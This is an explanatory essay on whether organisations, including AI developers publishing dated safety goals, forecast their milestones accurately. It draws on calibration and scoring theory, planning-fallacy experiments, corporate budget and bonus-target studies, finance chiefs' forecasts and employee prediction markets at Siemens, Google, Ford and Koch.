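# How accurately organisations forecast meeting their AI safety milestones

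## What it means for a forecast of meeting a target to be calibrated

Companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to publish dated goals for their safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), for example, sets dates for, among other things, a system that investigates cyber attacks with little or no human help, and central records of the company's own AI development. A safety milestone here means a safety measure, document or research result that a developer says it will have by a stated date. The term does not cover a model becoming capable of something dangerous, which developers watch for but do not promise to reach by a given date.

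Anthropic also says how confident it is of meeting some of its goals, but it uses words ("highly confident", "moderate confidence") rather than percentages, and its list goes back only to February 2026. Most of the evidence on how well organisations forecast their own targets therefore comes from outside AI: staff deadlines, company budgets, betting markets among employees, NASA projects, research portfolios and emissions pledges. Comparing such different records requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

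### Forecast, target and commitment

"We will have the monitoring system by July" can mean several things. An engineer who says it may be predicting when the work will be finished. A manager may mean that the company needs the system by July because a new model comes out in August. The head of policy, speaking to a regulator, may be making a promise on the company's behalf.

McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, distinguishes estimates, targets and commitments. An estimate, or forecast, is a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target is an outcome the business wants, and a commitment is a promise to deliver something specified, at a given quality, by a given date. The three can have different dates on the same project. For example, an engineer may forecast September while the target is July and the company promises October.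 McConnell adds that a target can be desirable, even mandatory, and still be unachievable. A textbook chapter, OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, makes the related criticism that businesses too often set goals without any forecast of whether they are realistic.

Only the forecast can be well or badly calibrated, not the target or a commitment to meet it. If a laboratory sets a stretch goal, gives itself an even chance of meeting it, and misses, the miss does not make its forecast wrong. But if the laboratory had committed to meeting the goal, people who relied on that commitment would have a grievance, whatever odds the laboratory privately held.

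Anthropic's wording mixes a promise, a target and a forecast. In February 2026 the company set a goal on data retention, meaning how long it keeps what customers send it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of finished or altered goals, preserves the text. The company promises that "we will complete" an internal analysis, gives April 1, 2026 as the "target date", and forecasts that it is "highly confident" it will finish the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that requires the roadmap, withdraws most of the promise by describing the goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which the company will grade itself. Some of the promise remains, because Anthropic also says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

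The policy describes the goals as ambitious yet achievable, but that phrase could describe a goal with a 60% chance of success or one with a 95% chance. In O'Reilly's list *Software Estimation Tips*, McConnell advises asking whether any single date is an estimate or really a target, and then how probable it is. He also warns against claiming to be "90% confident" without a quantitative basis for the figure.

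### Calibration and the outside view

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a calibrated organisation meets about 80% of the goals it gives an 80% chance of meeting. Overconfidence is one form of miscalibration, in which an organisation meets its goals less often than it predicted. Date ranges can also be overconfident. If an organisation says its ranges will contain the true date nine times in ten, but they contain it only five times in ten, the ranges are too narrow.

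People can make well-calibrated forecasts. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can judge such probabilities reliably. Rain forecasters can learn from thousands of similar days, whereas someone forecasting a project usually has only that project and must decide which earlier projects resemble it. Those earlier projects are the reference class, and the share of them that met their targets is the base rate.

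In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was making good progress. According to a longer extract, *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, he then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other groups that had tried to build a course from scratch, and to say how they had fared from the same stage onwards. After a long silence, the expert answered that about 40% had given up. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten.

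The team judged its progress using the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of one's own plan. The expert's answer gave the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar plans. From memory, he put the base rate for finishing at all at about 60%, and for finishing within seven years at zero. These figures are uncertain because they rest on one man's memory of an unstated number of cases, but that doesn't explain why he had not used information he had all along. The planning fallacy is expecting one's own project to finish sooner than similar ones did, despite knowing their record.

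The outside view also has a weakness, because someone must choose the reference class and a different choice gives a different base rate.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose a developer publishes twenty goals, gives each a 90% chance of being met, and meets fourteen. That is 70%, so the developer was overconfident by twenty percentage points. The usual measure for individual forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if met, 0 if not), averaged over all the goals. Lower scores are better. Each of the fourteen goals met scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the six missed scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.25.

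If the developer had forecast 70% every time, the score would have been (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 20 = 0.21. The confident forecasts in this example scored 0.25, the same score anyone would get by forecasting 50% every time.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain how the Brier score splits into calibration and refinement. Goals that received the same probability form a bin. Calibration is the squared difference between that probability and the share of goals in the bin that were met. If 70% of the goals given a probability of 0.9 were met, this is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Refinement is the variance of the outcomes inside the bin, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With several bins, each part is averaged across the bins, weighted by the number of goals in each, and the two averages always add up to the Brier score.

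The split shows a weakness of calibration as a test. A developer that forecasts 70% for every goal has a calibration part of zero, which is perfect, but its forecasts don't identify which goals are in trouble. Suppose a better-informed forecaster sorts the same twenty goals into ten easy ones at 90%, of which nine succeed, and ten hard ones at 50%, of which five succeed. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.17.

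| Forecasts for twenty goals, fourteen met | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every goal | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% for every goal | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every goal | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten goals (nine met), 50% for ten (five met) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The drop from 0.21 to 0.17 measures the value of distinguishing easy targets from hard ones. People who act on forecasts need that distinction because, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes, more refined predictions let them fit their decisions to what they stand to gain or lose. However, more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated. Foster and Hart say that experts should not be tested on calibration alone. A known mathematical result shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts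 by following a mechanical procedure.

Statisticians call the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures discrimination, or "resolution" (*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, 2023). People who run forecasting questions use "resolution" in an unrelated sense, to mean deciding under stated criteria whether the event happened. For safety milestones, the difficulty lies in making that decision.

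Foster and Hart also propose correcting forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the success rate on the earlier occasions when the forecaster stated it. This suits verbal forecasts too, because the label doesn't have to be a number. If a company has labelled ten goals "highly confident" and met eight, an outsider can read its next "highly confident" as roughly 80%, although collecting ten such goals is difficult.

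### How little a short record proves

If a developer has met six goals out of six, that record is only moderate evidence that its true success rate is 90% rather than 70%. Six successes in a row have probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53 at a 90% rate and 0.7⁶ = 0.12 at a 70% rate, a ratio of (0.9/0.7)⁶, or about 4.5. A reader who began by finding the two rates equally likely should now put about 82% probability on the higher one. Missing a seventh goal would undo most of that shift, because a miss is three times as likely at a 70% rate as at 90%, which cuts the odds from 4.5 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1.

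The same reasoning can be used to estimate how many goals a record must include to distinguish a true success rate of 90% from one of 70%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 9/7, and each failure divides them by 3. If the true rate is 90%, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.9 × ln(9/7) − 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.116 per goal. Starting from even odds, reaching ten to one therefore takes about twenty goals (ln 10 / 0.116 = 2.30 / 0.116).

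A simple pass mark gives a similar result. Suppose a record of twenty goals counts as "a 90% record" if at least seventeen succeed. A developer with a true rate of 90% passes with probability 87%, and a developer with a true rate of 70% passes with probability 11%. The rule therefore misclassifies each developer about one time in eight or nine. Reducing both error rates to around 5% takes about forty goals and a pass mark of thirty-three. Finer distinctions need more goals. Separating 90% from 80% takes about sixty by the logarithm method.

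These figures assume that the goals are independent, and goals inside one company rarely are. The same engineers work on several of them, and a reorganisation or security emergency can delay them all. The standard correction divides the number of goals, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty goals give about as precise an estimate of the success rate as four independent ones. If the company labels its goals "high" or "moderate" confidence, each label needs its own record.

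### Why a milestone is not like rain

The theory behind the Brier score assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. It holds for weather forecasting but not for an organisation forecasting its own milestone, because the organisation can work harder, move the target, or decide for itself what counts as success.

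Working harder is a legitimate way to make a forecast of meeting a target come true, and organisations often set targets to encourage it. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it publishes its goals as a "forcing function" to get many departments to work together. Microsoft's *Did you meet your estimate?* quotes McConnell as saying that a software estimate is mainly meant to show whether the targets are realistic enough for managers to steer the project to them, and only secondarily to predict. Managers can't steer a project to every target, and McConnell (2000) compares an unrealistic one to a suitcase too small for the clothes, which won't close however hard someone sits on the lid. But where steering is possible, a high success rate may reflect overtime, spare money or an easy target as much as foresight.

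Scoring also becomes less reliable when forecasters can influence the outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this generally fails when the prediction itself affects the event. They give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once printed, so there is no single right answer. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper rules can give experts an incentive to manipulate events.

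Scoring milestone forecasts can create a perverse incentive when the forecaster can affect the outcome. Suppose a manager has a goal with an even chance of success and a bonus that depends only on the Brier score, where lower is better. An honest forecast of 50% scores 0.25, but the manager can get a perfect score of 0 by forecasting 0% and cancelling the project.

When a forecast can affect the outcome, Boeken and colleagues propose making it conditional on the variable through which it does so. A milestone forecast might then be "60% with the present team, 85% if the team doubles". If the forecast affects the outcome only through staffing, each probability has a correct value that does not depend on the forecast. However, the researchers prove that ordinary scoring rules do not, in general, reward the forecaster for reporting these values.

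Anthropic moved the deadline for one of its goals and later judged how far it had met the goal. In April 2026 the company committed to finishing, by May 15, the first phase of a study of how its key work would run under extreme security. This phase consisted of an inventory of the parts needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the date to September 30, explaining that it had put the people and resources into a broader security goal. On October 19 it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built a prototype and an inventory, and had set aside physical security controls in favour of other work.

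A strict count would record this goal as missed, because it accepts only goals met in full by their original date. A lenient count would record it as met, because it also accepts goals met late, in part or after revision. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, and moving staff to more urgent security work may well have been the right decision. But unlike a rain forecaster, an organisation forecasting its own goals can postpone them and also judges whether they were met.

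In the twenty-goal example, these choices matter more than any refinement of the forecasts. If the developer withdraws three of its six failing goals before they fall due, its success rate rises from 70% to 82% (fourteen out of seventeen). If it keeps all twenty and a lenient judge counts three of the six misses as broadly achieved, the record becomes seventeen out of twenty, which clears the pass mark for a 90% forecaster. The Brier score then falls from 0.25 to 0.13, even though the forecasts are unchanged.

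## Staff deadlines and managers' budgets

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Yet many corporate managers have annual budgets that they can expect to meet eight or nine years out of ten. Both findings can be true because the time estimates are forecasts, while budgets are targets that an organisation can make as easy as it likes.

### Students' predictions of their own work

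In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 and to cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such cases are hard to interpret because the promoters of a public project may understate its cost and duration to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, open with several late construction projects, including the opera house, but then study coursework and household chores, where nobody needs to win approval for a project.

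In their first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would hand it in, as well as dates for if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days from the call, but the students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later.

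Only 29.7% of the students handed in their thesis by their best-estimate date. Their worst-case dates were later, at 48.6 days on average, and nearly all of the students should have met them, but only 48.7% did.

The predictions were still informative. Students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. In Brier score terms, the students had good discrimination but poor calibration. Someone who knew that theses at Waterloo ran about three weeks over could have removed the average error by adding three weeks to each best estimate.

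In the second study, 101 students described one school task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish in the coming week. They predicted when they would finish each task and, unlike the thesis students, stated as a percentage how certain they were of finishing by then. For school tasks, their average certainty was 74.1%, and they finished 37.1% on time. For the other tasks, their average certainty was 69.9%, and they finished 42.5% on time.

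If every student had stated the average figure of 74%, the Brier score for the school tasks would be 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The more certain students finished on time somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.29), but a correlation of that size can improve the score by at most 0.02.

To test whether the students were making optimistic predictions to look good, the researchers told some of them in advance that the study would compare their predictions with their results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. The students reported their own finishing times, which is a weakness, but the thesis study used official submission dates and found the same bias.

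Sixty-two of the students had an external deadline for their school task. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would need 5.9 days but took 11.0. 80.6% of them finished by the deadline, and 38.7% finished by the date they had predicted.

The deadlines allowed more than twice the time that these students thought they needed, so the students usually met them despite underestimating how long the work would take. A teacher who saw only the deadlines would have thought the students reliable, without knowing how inaccurate their predictions were. An outsider looking at an organisation's published dates has a similar problem. A high success rate may mean that the organisation forecasts well, or that it forecasts badly and publishes dates with plenty of room.

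### Why people set past delays aside

In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected. Buehler and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why knowing this did not affect students' next prediction.

In one study, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project. Of the thoughts on the audible tapes, 71% concerned the plan for the work, such as which evening was free or whose computer to use, while 3% concerned possible obstacles and 1% past problems. The students were 83.5% certain of finishing on time, but 43.6% did. The more certain students were not significantly more likely to finish on time, so a reader could not have used their stated confidence to rank the projects by their chance of being on time.

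The same students then recalled and explained a time when they had finished a project late and a time when a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary causes for their own lateness than for their friends', and causes more specific to the one project. A delay explained this way seems irrelevant to the next forecast. The researchers give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on a visit from the in-laws, and expects to get everything done this weekend because they are away.

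The explanation for a missed deadline, such as visiting in-laws or a broken computer, may be correct each time. The mistake is to treat each cause as a one-off when something similar happens on most projects. Organisations risk the same error when they review a missed date, because they may find a specific cause and leave the next date unchanged.

A further experiment tested whether reminding people of their past finishing times would make their predictions more accurate. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Students in a control group only predicted when they would finish. Those in a second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were told to keep this in mind. Those in a third group did the same, but also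 worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual habit, and then described a plausible series of events that would lead to that result.

| | Control | Recalled the past | Connected the past to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
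| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made no significant difference by itself. Students wrote down that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but then predicted that this time they would finish much earlier. Only the students who had to connect their past experience with the new task lost their optimism.

However, their predictions were no more accurate. They were still off by about two days on average, in one direction or the other, because these students now guessed too late as often as too early. This evidence suggests that the outside view corrects the average of a set of forecasts but doesn't show which projects will run late. Copying past results mechanically can also mislead, since these students would have been too pessimistic on average if they had predicted their usual finishing time, a day or so before the deadline.

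People can also be too pessimistic when they forecast someone else's work. In the last of the five studies, observers predicted when other students would finish the tutorial. They made more use of the students' past experience than the students themselves had, and they overestimated how long the work would take. An outsider who has a list of a company's past delays will therefore not necessarily forecast its next date accurately.

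All these experiments involved students working alone for days or weeks, so it is unclear how far they apply to an engineering team with a budget and a project manager. Buehler and colleagues cite a workplace study by Kidd (1970), in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. Working in a group does not seem to help. The British Psychological Society summarises three studies by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) in which people made more optimistic time estimates in groups than alone. Their notes suggested that in a group they thought more about encouraging things, such as their own skill or their team-mates' apparent ability. The researchers suggest collecting separate forecasts from individuals and combining them, which is also the idea behind a prediction market among employees.

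### Budgets that managers expect to meet

*The achievability of budget targets in profit centers* (Merchant and Manzoni, 1989) reported on how twelve corporations set annual budgets for 54 profit centres, which are divisions with their own profit figures. Most of the targets were achievable, on average, in eight or nine years out of ten. Most management accounting textbooks of the time instead recommended targets that a division would reach less than half the time, on the theory that a hard target motivates people best.

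That figure describes how difficult the corporations made their targets, not how many budgets were met. It shows that a large company may consider an 80% or 90% chance of success appropriate for a target. Managers told the researchers that such budgets were still a considerable challenge. They also thought that achievable budgets improved corporate reporting, resource planning and control, and even motivation when other parts of the control system supported them. Achievable budgets help with planning because, if headquarters hires staff and promises earnings to investors based on its divisions' budgets, a shortfall does more damage than exceeding the budget does good.

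Managers can reach this success rate without any skill in forecasting, by setting budget targets below the profit they expect. Suppose a division expects a profit of $10 million, and its results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that figure with a standard deviation of $2 million. It has a 50% chance of meeting a target of $10 million, an 80% chance of meeting one of $8.3 million, and a 90% chance of meeting one of $7.4 million. The forecast is the same in all three cases, but lowering the target by about a quarter raises the expected number of successes in ten years from five to nine.

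Headquarters may choose the lower figure openly. But the division's manager usually knows more about its prospects than headquarters does, and may quietly report an expected profit of $8 million while actually expecting $10 million. Accountants call the difference budgetary slack. Managers have a clear motive to create slack when a bonus depends on meeting the target. The motive is stronger if headquarters raises next year's target whenever a manager beats this year's, which economists call ratcheting. A manager who expects ratcheting has a reason to hold back both effort and information.

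Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues (2012) set out this argument in *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* and examined how far it holds in practice. Between May and July 2009 they surveyed senior executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 666 American companies and business units. The typical entity was a private firm with about 200 employees. They asked how likely the executives were to meet their 2009 bonus targets, the performance that would earn the full target bonus.

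The average answer for earnings targets was 49%, far below the eight or nine years in ten that Merchant and Manzoni found. The recession of 2008–2009 is an obvious reason. In 2008, 54% of the entities missed their earnings target. The average target fell from a profit of 8.8% of sales for 2008 to 8.0% for 2009, but the average firm had earned only 6.0% in 2008, so many firms needed their profits to recover during the recession to meet their 2009 targets.

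The recession is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also had a smaller survey of 90 entities from 2005, before the downturn, in which executives with a positive earnings target put their chance of meeting it at 64% on average. The two studies also covered different organisations and targets. Merchant and Manzoni looked at budgets in divisions of large corporations, whereas the later survey asked mostly small private firms about bonuses. The "eight or nine years in ten" figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for corporate targets in general.

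Executives were more confident about objective nonfinancial targets, with an average of 69%. These targets are the survey's closest equivalent to safety milestones, since a recession affects sales more directly than it affects whether a team completes a piece of work. The 69% reflects only what executives believed in the middle of 2009, before anyone could know whether they were right.

Their confidence depended heavily on the year before. The table gives the median stated chance of meeting the 2009 earnings target.

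| Return on sales in 2008 | Met the 2008 target | Missed the 2008 target |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 70% | 50% |
| Below the median | 62.5% | 40% |

Indjejikian and colleagues argue that some firms deliberately keep targets easy to reward managers who perform well, which removes the managers' reason to hold back. Profitable firms rarely raised a target after beating it, and they cut it substantially after a miss. Among profitable firms that missed their 2008 target, the median shortfall was 2.78% of sales and the median cut in the next target was 2.08%. Less profitable firms fell short by almost the same amount, 2.72%, but cut their targets by only 0.42%.

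The researchers treat the stated likelihood of meeting a target as a measure of how hard the target was, but executives who have just had a good year may feel more confident. The size of the cuts in targets supports the researchers' view, because it does not depend on how confident executives feel. Both difficulty and confidence probably affect the stated likelihood.

Either way, an organisation that met its last target is more likely to meet the next one, provided it keeps setting targets in the same way. Its past success rate is therefore useful for predicting the next outcome, but is much weaker evidence that it forecasts well. Anthropic describes its safety goals as "ambitious but achievable", which would also describe most of the budgets in Merchant and Manzoni's study.

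Some targets were unusually hard to meet for a reason unrelated to motivation. Firms seemed reluctant to set a loss as their official target, even when they expected one, and many chose exactly zero, apparently because it looked respectable. Executives with a zero target gave themselves a 31% chance of meeting it, compared with 52% for those with a positive target. The 2005 survey found the same 31% for zero targets. A completion date chosen because it falls at the end of a quarter, or just before a conference, could have the same problem.

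### Finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market

To set a target they have a 90% chance of meeting, managers need to know roughly how much results vary. If they underestimate the variation, they will miss the target more often than they expect. Duke University's survey of American finance chiefs is an unusually large test of how well senior managers judge variation, although the forecasts are about the stock market, not their firms' own targets.

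Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, the university sent a short questionnaire to between 2,000 and 3,000 financial officers, of whom 5% to 8% usually replied. It asked for the expected return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. It also asked for a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, so the range between them should contain the return 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 of these one-year forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* and found that the range contained the return 36.3% of the time.

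This result is less certain than the number of forecasts makes it look. Everyone who replied in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and the one-year periods overlap from quarter to quarter, so the forecasts cover only about ten separate years. A single crash can make hundreds of them wrong at once. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 finance chiefs gave a range that included the following year's return, a fall of 47.2%.

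The width of the ranges is better evidence, because it does not depend on what happened in a few bad years. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the 10th and 90th percentiles of historical one-year returns were 42.2 points apart. Only 3.4% of finance chiefs gave a range wider than that. Even in the least volatile quarters, when a narrow range might be reasonable, only 59% of returns fell inside the 80% ranges.

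The finance chiefs' errors differed from the students'. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data by several years and found that the finance chiefs' average forecast was a return of about 5%, the same as the average actual return. So they were not too optimistic about the market, but they were too sure of their forecasts. Their ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, while actual returns had one of 17.1%. If returns follow a normal distribution, an 80% range based on the smaller figure should contain the actual return 32% of the time, close to the 31.5% observed in the extended data.

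Practice did little to correct this. Boutros and colleagues followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts and found that after the return fell outside their range, they widened the next one by only about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. At that rate, they would need fourteen misses to reach the historical width of about 40 points. The adjustment also shrank with experience, from 3 points after a first miss to nothing by the ninth. In the surveys from late 2011 onwards, the 80% ranges contained the return only 24% of the time.

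The researchers explain this with a model in which a person updates their beliefs about how much market returns vary. Someone who starts with a firm belief that returns vary little will treat a surprising year as a fluke and hardly change that belief. Each further year of observation also makes the belief firmer. The data fit this model, because the finance chiefs who started with the worst calibration learned least. They widened their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those who started with the best calibration. They resemble the students who attributed each delay to a cause that would not recur, although the students were explaining their own work and the finance chiefs had no control over the market.

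### From the stock market to a firm's own targets

It is less certain that the same people misjudge their own companies as badly. Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they put the implied standard deviation of those project returns at 5.3%, compared with a benchmark of 36.5% for the volatility of return on invested capital among listed American firms. The comparison is loose, because a firm may expect steadier returns from a chosen project than from its business as a whole. It also doesn't check the ranges against how the projects turned out. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone.

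Suppose managers forecast the average result correctly but, like the finance chiefs forecasting the stock market, believe that results vary only about a third as much as they really do. They set a target far enough below their forecast to give what they think is a chosen chance of success. If results are normally distributed, the real chances are as follows.

| Chance of success that managers believe they have | Real chance of success |
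|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 77% |

The error does no harm to a target with a 50% chance of being met, because half of the results still fall on each side of a correct forecast. The error grows as managers aim for more certainty. If they are also too optimistic about the average result, as the students were about their finishing dates, every figure in the right-hand column falls further. Deadlines are especially vulnerable because projects can easily run months late but rarely finish months early.

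These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. A finance chief cannot influence the S&P 500, but a manager who is behind budget in September still has three months to cut costs or bring forward a sale. Students with a deadline also caught up, finishing just in time after leaving the work late. This freedom to respond may explain how organisations can have achievable budgets and still judge risk poorly. It also means that the success rate depends on how much an organisation can change once it sees that it is falling behind. A division can postpone training spending to meet a profit figure, whereas a research team waiting for an experiment to work may have nothing comparable to postpone.

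## Employee prediction markets on project deadlines

People working on a project often know it is running late before the official plan shows a delay. In the late 1990s, Gerhard Ortner tested whether a betting market could reveal that knowledge at Siemens Austria, where employees traded on whether the firm would deliver a software project on time. The market price implied that the firm would certainly miss the deadline, although Siemens's planning tools suggested that it could deliver on time.

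*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for a lending company, reports that the Siemens market predicted deadlines better than other methods, so the pessimists were evidently right. It also quotes the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who found it striking that this market and a similar one at Hewlett-Packard forecast so well with only 20 to 60 traders. But the Siemens result concerns one project, and anyone who expected every software project to be late would have made the same forecast.

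### How trades become a probability

Suppose a project is due on September 30. The organiser of the market issues "on time" shares, which pay $1 if the team finishes by then, and "late" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two will pay, so the organiser can sell a pair for $1 without risk. Employees then trade the shares with one another.

An "on time" share pays $1 if the project meets its deadline, so its average value in dollars equals the probability of finishing on time. If these shares sell for 60 cents, an engineer who puts that probability at 40% thinks they are worth only 40 cents. She sells hers or buys "late" shares, which pushes the "on time" price down. A more hopeful colleague may push it back up. The price settles when nobody thinks it is wrong enough to risk more money on. A price of 52 cents can then be read as a 52% chance of finishing on time.

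In a small market, the engineer may find nobody to trade with. Some companies therefore use software that always offers to buy or sell, and that sets the price with a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the software has sold *a* "on time" shares and *l* "late" shares, the price of a "late" share in dollars is

e^(l/b) / (e^(a/b) + e^(l/b))

where *b* controls how far each purchase moves the price. With *b* set at 100 and no shares sold, the price is 50 cents. An engineer who thinks the project has a 70% chance of being late starts buying "late" shares, each slightly dearer than the last. After about 85 shares the price reaches 70 cents, and she stops because the next share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. She has paid about $51. She will gain $34 if the project is late and lose the $51 if it is on time, so by her own estimate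 she can expect to make about $8. The organiser can lose at most $69, however much people trade.

The scoring formula is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. It reliably rewards an employee for giving her honest forecast only if she cannot make the project late herself.

The price also reflects some traders' opinions more than others'. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model employees who bet on a deadline. In their model, the logarithm of the odds implied by the price is an average of the traders' own log odds, weighted by each trader's willingness to take risks. If two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 80% and 30%, the price is 57 cents. If the optimist is three times as willing to take risks, the price rises to 70 cents. This result depends on a special assumption about attitudes to risk, and Ottaviani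 and Sørensen expect that under other assumptions the price would be a biased estimate of the probability.

### The markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

The best evidence on how such markets perform comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which uses trading data from three large companies. This draft identifies the third company as Koch Industries, a basic-materials group that the published version (2015) calls Firm X.

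| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |

Only Google ran markets on deadlines, and these made up 15% of its questions. The deadline questions came from the company's quarterly goals (objectives and key results), more than 60% of which had a market. Google officially advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time, so calibrated market prices should have implied many misses. Employees traded in play money, which they could convert into raffle tickets for prizes totalling $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

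To check calibration, Cowgill and Zitzewitz sorted trades into twenty price bands, each five cents wide, and compared each band's average price with its average payoff. Google's and Koch's prices were roughly calibrated, though shares priced below 20 cents paid off slightly more often than their price implied, and shares above that slightly less often. Ford's sales markets were also mostly accurate, but its markets on car features were not. Traders in the feature markets bet on whether an idea such as an in-car vacuum cleaner would win enough support in a focus group, and they overrated nearly every feature priced below 70 cents. The study's fitted line implies that a feature priced at 50 cents succeeded about 26% of the time. Those markets ran in that form for only two weeks, so traders had little time to learn.

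The market prices also compared well with forecasts from the companies' own experts. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly sales had a mean squared error 26% lower than the professional forecaster's, although with only 78 forecasts the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The market's error was 27% lower at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. The experts at Google and Koch were a weaker benchmark than the forecaster at Ford, because when the organisers wrote the questions they had only asked the experts to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges or to name a midpoint.

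These comparisons covered car sales, demand for Google's products and economic statistics, but not deadlines. The study therefore doesn't show that employees' bets on a deadline are more accurate than the project manager's forecast. The only direct evidence on that point comes from the single project at Siemens.

### Optimism about Google's own deadlines

Traders in Google's prediction markets were much too optimistic about deadlines, even though the markets' prices looked calibrated overall. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prices with payoffs for different subjects and estimated that, in the 38 markets on project completion, "on time" shares were overpriced by about 24 cents and "late" shares underpriced by about the same amount, with a margin of error of about 13 cents. The table shows what these estimates imply at three prices.

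| Price of the share | "On time" shares that paid | "Late" shares that paid | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 10% | 58% | 34% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 73% | 49% |
| 70 cents | 40% | 88% | 64% |

The last column shows how a market can pass a calibration test and still mislead managers about their deadlines. Each price band contains both kinds of share, and their errors largely cancel. When "on time" traded at 70 cents, a manager should have expected a 40% chance of success. That gap is nearly as large as the one Buehler and colleagues found for students' school tasks.

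Google's traders showed no statistically significant optimism on questions about demand for the company's products or about product quality. On outside news they were pessimistic, underpricing outcomes good for Google by about 11 cents. Koch's traders, who bet almost entirely on outside events, showed hardly any consistent bias. So a company's record of forecasting the economy or its competitors is a poor guide to how well its staff forecast their own work.

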